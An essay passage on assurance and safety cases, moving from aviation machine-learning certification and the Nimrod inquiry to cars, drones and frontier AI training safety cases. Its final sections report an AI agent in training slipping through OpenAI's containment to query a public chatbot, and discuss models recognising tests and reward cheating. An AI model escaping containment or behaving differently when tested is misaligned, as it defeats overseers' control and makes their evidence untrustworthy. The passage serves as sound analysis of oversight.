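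They offer little evidence for the other premises because their aim was to work out the argument. Their example is an existing network, which its developers trained on 179,327 simulated images and tested on 26,396. The error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daylight conditions and 15.7 at night, about four to six times worse. The score combines squared errors in distance and angle into one number, so it doesn't show how often the aircraft would leave the runway. All the images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, at a single runway, so the results don't cover the views from the nose and the left wing, or any other airport.

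An earlier study by the same group, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), shows how much of such a case depends on reviewers. It used a level D function, a neural network that monitors the backup battery of a flight recorder. Nine premises applied at that level, and none relied on a proof. For six, the proposed evidence was that a reviewer would examine a document or data set, and for the other three it was a test.

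Daw and Holloway report that the battery study established innocuity but couldn't fully show intent or correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. The data came from four batteries in a laboratory. The innocuity result is puzzling, because in the 2023 argument a network has innocuity only if it also has correctness. Perhaps wrong estimates did no unacceptable harm in a level D function, but that explanation wouldn't apply at level A.

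### Opening up a proof

In most assurance cases, a proof appears as a single circle at the bottom of the tree, labelled, for example, "verified by the tool", so the reader can't see what the tool assumed. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai replace that circle with a separate argument. Their example uses the autopilot of the Swift, an unmanned NASA aircraft, and a code-analysis tool called AutoCert.

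The claim is that the autopilot correctly computes the command to the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, during descent. The steps are:

1. An engineer translates the claim from English into AutoCert's input language.
2. AutoCert analyses the code and works out what must be true at particular places in it for the claim to hold.
3. It breaks these facts down into small logical statements, called verification conditions.
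4. Automatic theorem provers try to prove each statement.
5. Another program, AdvoCATE, turns the record of all this into a GSN tree and attaches it beneath the original claim.

A reviewer can now follow the claim down to individual proofs and the lines of code they concern. The tree also shows where people are still involved. An engineer has to inspect the code if AutoCert can't break down a requirement, and someone has to check the translation in the first step. The provers also rely on axioms, facts about the mathematics and the functions in the code. Denney and Pai explain that a team can simply assume an axiom, inspect it, or test it against a working model.

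Suppose one axiom says that headings run from 0 to 360 degrees, while the aircraft's compass reports them from −180 to 180. The proof is valid but doesn't apply to this aircraft. If the safety argument shows the proof only as a single circle at the bottom of the tree, the mismatch stays hidden in the tool's files. In the expanded argument, a navigation specialist who can't read a formal proof could spot it.

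Denney and Pai also matched parts of the tree to objectives in DO-333, such as showing that every requirement has a proof and that the code traces to requirements. This lets an applicant use the same material for a conventional approval. But they had built the link for only one tool and didn't test whether reviewers find more mistakes with it. Even for one claim, the full tree is so large that they suggest hiding some proof steps.

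### Producing evidence as the software takes shape

Denney and Pai start from a finished program, whereas DesCert (Design for Certification) tried to produce the evidence during development. DesCert was part of a programme on faster software certification at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its team came from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington.

The team's 2022 report describes work on the fail-safe module of ArduCopter, open-source drone software. The module determines what the drone should do when, for example, it loses its radio link. Engineers wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English that a tool could check for gaps and contradictions and use to generate tests. They gave each part of the design a contract specifying what it needs from the other parts and what it guarantees in return, and used other tools to check the code.

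The project aimed for what the team calls an efficient argument, one in which a mistake is easy to find. A claim that "the module is robust" is hard to refute, but a single counterexample can refute the claim that, in every mode listed in a table, the drone starts to return within two seconds of losing its link.

The same DARPA programme funded RACK, a shared database for evidence. Paul and colleagues describe it as storing requirements, hazards, test results and the output of proof tools, along with the links between them. A certifier can look up which requirement is meant to deal with each hazard and find any hazard that has none. But a trace link doesn't show whether the requirement is good enough. DesCert worked on research software and not on an application to the FAA, so it hasn't shown how much time an authority would save.

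### What a doubtful assumption does to a proof

Suppose an engineer proves that the runway system never steers on a wrong estimate, on the assumption that no two cameras are ever wrong in the same way at the same time. With A for the assumption and C for the conclusion, the probability that the conclusion is true is:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

If the tool is sound, the proof makes P(C | A) equal to 1. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure of assumption A, and thinks there is an even chance that the system never steers wrongly if A is false. Then P(C) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the team had relied on tests that left it 99 per cent sure of the logic, P(C) would have been 0.941, so the proof adds less than one percentage point. Doubt about the cameras still lowers P(C) by five points, so the next month's work should go into the cameras.

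Doubts about several assumptions can add up. If a proof needs five assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, and nobody knows how they depend on one another, the proof guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 75 per cent likely.

The effect is even stronger when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an assumption is false, and that the system would then fail once in 100,000 hours. The average failure rate over both possibilities is at least 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, even if the proof rules out every failure when the assumption is true.

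### Whether to put a number on confidence

An authority has to accept or reject the whole safety case, and an argument tree with hundreds of branches doesn't show which are weak. One approach is to give each piece of evidence a confidence score and use these to calculate a score for the top claim. Denney and Pai, with Ibrahim Habli, proposed doing this in 2011 with a network of conditional probabilities. Other methods let the assessor leave some belief uncommitted, to separate ignorance from evidence against a claim. Supporters say that the scores make disagreements specific and show where more work would help most.

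Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who had reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, reviewed about a dozen such methods in a 2017 paper. They found little evidence that any method gives trustworthy results when working engineers use it. Most proposals came with one worked example that produced a plausible number. Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples in which the methods produced implausible numbers.

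Averaging or multiplying the confidence scores for individual hazards can give a misleading score for the whole safety case. Suppose a case covers 100 hazards, with a confidence of 0.99 for 99 of them and zero for the last, which is known but untreated. Averaging gives 0.98, which hides the untreated hazard, while multiplying correctly gives zero. But if the engineers handle all 100 hazards well, at 0.99 each, multiplying gives only 0.37, while a careless team that lists just ten hazards at 0.99 each gets 0.90. Neither rule lowers the score for a hazard that nobody thought of.

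Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept much of this criticism. They have set out their approach, Assurance 2.0, from 2020 onwards. In it, assessors judge the logic before calculating anything. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Where that doesn't hold, the author has to add the missing condition as a separate claim, such as "these are all the hazards", and support it. The assessors then search for doubts. They have to refute each one, change the design or the argument, or openly accept it as a residual risk and give a reason for thinking it small. They should stop only when they can't think of any realistic new information that would change the decision.

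A case with an ignored hazard fails this test and is not scored. For cases that pass, Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities, chiefly to compare pieces of evidence. The useful measure is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the claim were true as if it were false. Suppose reviewers approve 95 per cent of correct programs but also 60 per cent of faulty ones. Their approval is about 1.6 times as likely for a correct program as for a faulty one. If a prover succeeds on 95 per cent of correct programs and on one faulty program in 1,000, its success is 950 times as likely for a correct one. For the claim that the requirement is right, the prover's ratio is about 1, because it succeeds about as often when the requirement is wrong.

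This seems a better order of work than scoring a case straight away. Making "these are all the hazards" a separate claim makes it easier to see and challenge, but someone still has to make the hardest judgement, which is whether to believe it. Assessors may run out of doubts only because they can't think of what else could be wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked into a bay and touched a very hot air pipe. The danger had existed for decades, and the aircraft had a recent safety case meant to find such dangers.

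Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and the inquiry found that it hadn't made this clear to the ministry. The ministry's project team and QinetiQ failed to catch the problem.

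Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. The bay where the fire started was on their list of hazards, but nobody assessed it properly.

The Nimrod inquiry shows that a written argument and an independent adviser aren't enough when everyone expects the same answer. It doesn't show that assurance cases are worse than lists of objectives. The 737 MAX went through a process built on rules and standards, and a wrong belief about safety survived several layers of review there too.

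### What is known about reviewers

In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease examined real safety arguments that professionals had worked on, including ones for air traffic management and nuclear waste storage. They found fallacies such as leaving out important evidence, drawing conclusions the evidence didn't support, and generalising from too few cases. The sample was too small to show how common fallacies are across the industry.

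Formal logic tools can detect some flaws in a safety argument, such as circular reasoning or a claim with no support. They can't detect that a test report is irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support, or that a damaging report is missing. In a 2015 survey of proposals for formalising assurance arguments, Graydon found little evidence for the claimed benefits.

The Nimrod reviewers' mistake resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies on whether the death penalty deters murder, one supporting each side. Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing, even though the researchers had switched which method went with which result between groups. Certification engineers have training and professional duties that the students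 lacked, so the effect on them may be smaller. But an assurance case puts them in a similar position because it starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then presents the evidence for it.

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to safety cases because people who set out to prove a system safe will usually succeed. She argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

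### Remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to change what their writers look for. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the risk, and written by people who know the aircraft instead of outside contractors. Keeping them short and simple conflicts with the push for more detail. A busy official is likely to sign an automatically generated argument with a thousand nodes without reading it. One compromise is to keep the main argument to a few pages, including every assumption that a person has to accept, and store the proof steps in a database for anyone who wants to check them.

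Recording doubts addresses bias more directly, and it has some experimental support. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people showed less of this bias when asked to consider how they would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did much less. A reviewer could apply this to a successful proof by asking what would still be wrong with the landing system if the proof had been about the wrong requirement. Paul and colleagues note that other researchers have begun to add recorded doubts to Overarching Properties arguments for three machine-learning systems.

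Paying a second team to look for faults in the safety case would give someone a reason to find them. The team would need access to the raw evidence and the right to report directly to the authority, because the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case depended on the same customer and worked to the same deadline as the team that wrote it.

No published trial appears to show that any of these measures reduces accidents, and accidents are too rare for a trial to show this. Researchers have tested inspections by planting faults in requirements documents, and they could run a similar, smaller experiment on assurance cases. They could omit a hazard and insert a false assumption and an irrelevant proof in several versions of one assurance case, then count how many of these flaws experienced certifiers find in each version.

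## Using these methods for cars, other robots and general-purpose AI

An airliner can't carry passengers until an authority has approved its design. Most autonomous systems outside aviation don't need this kind of approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which include little about how an automated driver should behave, and the federal regulator can order a recall afterwards. California also requires a permit before driverless cars may use public roads. The European Union's rules are closer to aviation's, because an authority has to approve an automated driving system before it goes on sale.

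Engineers outside aviation have borrowed the written safety argument more readily than the authority that judges it.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for evaluating the safety case of a vehicle or other product that works without human supervision. The latest edition is probably the third, which added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard lists topics that the safety case should cover but doesn't prescribe a technology. A company may leave out topics that don't apply to its vehicle. Under the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and designers are expected to add items of their own.

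*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by one of the standard's main contributors, describes two kinds of check. Experts on the development team assess the technical substance, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor is allowed to be an employee of the company, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* also reports. The company doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside. UL revised the assessment rules in the second edition (March 2022), so some of these details may have changed.

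An auditor working this way could confirm that a claim about detecting pedestrians at night links to a test report, without judging whether the tests included enough people in dark clothes. DO-178C has a similarly weak rule on independence, but an authority can examine the evidence and refuse approval. UL 4600 does not require an authority's approval before the vehicle is used, though a separate law may.

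AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, covers only the learned component of a system. AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it. Each stage includes a template for part of the safety argument. One worked example is a car that must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.

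A reviewer checks whether the component's requirements follow from the system's safety requirements, whether the team has justified its choice of data, and whether the model still meets its requirements once installed. The people who verify the model use data that its developers haven't seen. AMLAS doesn't say who must review the finished argument, and no authority has to accept it. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it can't correct a bad hazard assessment.

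### Matching the check to the decision

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers and checking each in a different way. The Reactions Layer handles immediate control, as an autopilot does. The Rules Layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air, in normal situations. The Principles Layer deals with unusual situations, including those where the system may have to break a rule.

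Consider a driverless delivery van that comes up behind a broken-down lorry. The only way past is over a solid centre line.

| Layer | The van's task | Suitable checks | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Steer around the lorry and brake if something appears | Proofs about the control system, simulation, road tests | Whether the model of the van and the road is close enough |
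| Rules | Stay behind the line and give way to oncoming traffic | Model checking, theorem proving, run-time checks, tests | What the traffic rules mean in precise terms |
| Principles | Decide whether crossing the line is justified | Model checking of explicit decision rules, a run-time monitor | When breaking a rule is acceptable |

Suppose the van needs six seconds and 30 metres to get past the lorry. An oncoming car at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) covers 84 metres in that time, so the van may pull out only if the road is clear for at least 114 metres. A model checker can prove that the van never pulls out when its sensors report a shorter gap. But if the oncoming car is doing 20 metres per second, the van needs 150 metres, and it could still pull out with only 114 despite the proof. Someone has to choose what speed to assume, and road tests have to show that the sensors can detect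 a car at the distance that speed requires.

A van that waits behind the lorry forever would satisfy every requirement about collisions. Fisher and colleagues give a similar example of an air traffic control system that avoids all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They want regulators to specify how much work a system must do as well as what it must avoid. For the van, regulators might limit how long it may block the road.

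Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for missing requirements by starting with the licence a human would need for the same job. Engineers list what the examiner tests and then what the examiner takes for granted. For example, a driving examiner assumes that a candidate knows a child may follow a ball into the road, but somebody has to make sure that a self-driving van allows for it. Some human requirements no longer apply, such as checks for an aggressive temperament. Others need a different test, because software can store the whole rule book and still fail to apply it.

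The framework shows clearly where a proof about the van would help, but its weakness is that all three layers depend on perception. If a learned component overlooks a grey car in the rain, the Rules Layer will correctly apply the rule for an empty road even though the car is there. Some companies also train a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, which leaves no separate set of rules to inspect. The Principles Layer is the least developed. Fisher and colleagues found a few formal methods for it but knew of no proposals for testing it.

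### Widening permission in stages

The van's makers might instead ask for permission to use it only on quiet streets at first. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose approving a system for specific uses, each in a specific context, and revising the list as evidence accumulates. They compare this to drug regulation, in which regulators approve a medicine for limited uses before broader ones.

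Testing has three stages. In early-phase testing, engineers work in a laboratory and build a formal model of the system. In transitional testing, they put the system in real but controlled surroundings and look for conditions in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, they closely supervise the system as it operates within its permitted uses, partly to find out whether it does what its users want. The engineers can return to an earlier stage whenever they learn that the model was wrong.

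The example in the paper is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot below. The connection drops with probability p₁ at each step and returns with probability p₂. The requirement, in logic, is:

¬Crash U Goal

This means that the drone reaches its goal without crashing first. Bakirtzis and colleagues represented the streets as a grid and used a model checker to calculate the best flight plan and its chance of success. At first they assumed that p₁ and p₂ were equal, which gave a success rate of at least about 93 per cent. If tests show that the two differ, engineers rerun the calculation with separate values and might then permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. Suburbs could meet that limit, but a city centre, with its concrete buildings, might need extra signal towers.

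In another version, the drone could wait on rooftops, and the calculation produced a plan that succeeded whatever the two probabilities were. But the drone might have to wait a very long time, so engineers would need to add battery charge to the model. The 93 per cent figure also combines crashes with parcels that never arrive, which an authority would want to see separately.

For the van, the first approved pair might be deliveries in daylight on streets with a 30 km/h limit. Suppose the authority will add faster roads once it is 95 per cent confident that fewer than one overtaking manoeuvre in 10,000 is dangerous. By the 3/p rule, that takes about 30,000 manoeuvres without a dangerous one. Fifty vans that each overtake four times a day would complete that many in 150 days. If the company updates the software every six weeks, however, each version completes only 8,400, enough to support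 a claim of about one in 2,800. Results from 30 km/h streets are also weak evidence of safety on faster ones, where the necessary gap is longer.

Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that formal models needn't cover everything, because testing makes up for what the models leave out. That is reasonable when failures are frequent enough to appear in tests, but for rare failures the authority still has to trust the model.

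California already approves self-driving cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over, a manoeuvre intended to make the situation safer. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Staged approval depends on honest data from the companies seeking permits and on a regulator willing to withdraw them.

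### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The same large language model might write a letter, fix a program or, as an agent, carry out a long series of actions on other computers. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that developers of the most capable models should adopt safety cases, either voluntarily or under regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute has also promoted them. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment "in a given context", and a general-purpose model has no such context until somebody chooses one.

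In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover three kinds of protection:

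- **Alignment training.** Developers look for flawed exercises that reward a model for cheating. They also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- **Containment.** They isolate the model from outside systems, attack their own defences to find gaps, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Other software watches for misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically.

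*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's planned review of training runs. A colleague looks for flaws in the training team's argument and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of safety and research and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

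The dissent report is a sensible answer to the confirmation bias that ruined the Nimrod safety case, but its author and everyone with a veto work for the developer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary written days later, doubts that the plan would be enough but calls it "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carries it out in full.

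According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to the public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the thresholds. It suggested basing them partly on how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories.

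State law adds little outside checking so far. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework, disclose how they use outside evaluators and report critical incidents to the state. It doesn't require an independent audit, because legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft. The audit requirements in newer state laws are unconfirmed. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state legislation until Congress passed them.

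### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want stronger evidence than a written argument. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts. A world model, W, describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification, S, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that for a system π:

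P(π violates S in W) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of a violation.

The drone monitor described earlier has the same form on a small scale. Its world model consists of the drone's braking rate, the switching delay and the sensor errors, and its specification is the 30-metre limit. The switching condition supplies the proof, which holds whatever the network commands. The best argument for the approach is that a cautious world model can cover many possible behaviours without predicting which one will occur.

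Critics object that no proof can show that W matches the world or that S captures what people care about. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the models and measurements needed for strong guarantees about the physical world are unlikely to be available soon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee" an AI system's safety in the real world. The company still wants a safety case to give a checkable argument, ideally with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

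The objection is strongest for a general-purpose assistant. If someone asks how two chemicals react, the same answer might help a factory or a poisoner. The world model would have to predict what the person does next, and the specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check. Any doubt about the world model would limit how far the proof could be trusted, as doubt about the cameras did for the runway system.

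Supporters can reply that they needn't start with an assistant. An AI system could design a controller for an electricity grid, and a verifier could check the controller against equations that engineers already trust. Engineers would still have to validate those equations by measurement, but in a bounded system they know roughly what to measure.

### The conditions behind aviation's record

Aviation's methods work alongside institutions that other fields may lack.

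| Condition | Civil aviation | Self-driving vehicles | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded functions | Yes, in writing | Partly: one task in limited areas, but on open streets | Not for the model, though more so for the sandbox around it |
| Slow design change | Aircraft types stay in production for decades | Frequent software updates | New models within months or weeks |
| Authority able to refuse | Yes | In the European Union and some American states | Generally not before release |
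| Accident investigation | Independent national bodies | Independent for some crashes | Mostly by the developer |
| Shared service data | Defect reports, and corrective orders to all operators | Crash reports to the American regulator, while most driving data stay private | Some incident reports, but no common system |

Self-driving cars need far fewer hours of operation than aircraft to demonstrate their safety. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. At 30 miles per hour that is about nine million hours, compared with the three billion needed to show that a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft is rare enough. Waymo, the largest American operator, had passed 100 million driverless miles by July 2025,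 so a large fleet can collect this much evidence, although its software changes along the way. Road authorities could therefore rely more on measured results than aviation authorities can, provided companies share them.

The case for applying aviation's methods to general-purpose AI is strongest for the conventional parts of the system. OpenAI's containment uses sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, which engineers can specify, review and in some cases prove correct. For example, researchers completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in 2009. "The model can't reach the internet" is also a much better claim for a safety case than "the model is safe", because it is easier to refute. An agent in training provided a counterexample in September 2026, when it got through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A proof about the virtual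 machine wouldn't have revealed a network route that was missing from the formal model, but a reviewer could have checked the network against a written list of permitted routes.

Aviation didn't begin with all five conditions in place either. The United States started certifying aircraft and investigating crashes under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, when designs were changing quickly and few people knew how to judge them. By that reasoning, authorities shouldn't wait for AI to stabilize before they start certifying systems and investigating incidents. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could begin to share incident data even without the power to block a release.

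The first argument against applying these methods elsewhere concerns the list of hazards. Fisher and colleagues point out that current certification often assumes that the hazards are finite, that people can identify them all beforehand, and that they won't change during the system's life. An aircraft's landing system nearly meets those assumptions, but a model that can write and run its own programs doesn't, so there is little support for claiming that its list of hazards is complete.

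Test results may also be weaker evidence for AI models than for aircraft components. Aviation calculations assume that a component behaves the same way in a test as in service. Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption with software that detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only during them. An AI model that recognises a test might also behave differently, even if nobody programmed it to, and a thousand clean results could then be almost no evidence of how it behaves in use. OpenAI's plan to measure whether models recognise tests addresses the right problem, but a model might also recognise that measurement as a test.

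Finally, a safety case can do harm if nobody outside the company can reject it. An AI developer under commercial pressure could repeat the Nimrod's failure even with a longer and better-organised safety case. In November OpenAI cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, as an example of its caution. That decision shows that a company can refuse its own product, but not that it would do so when a competitor was about to overtake it, which is when an authority's refusal would matter most.
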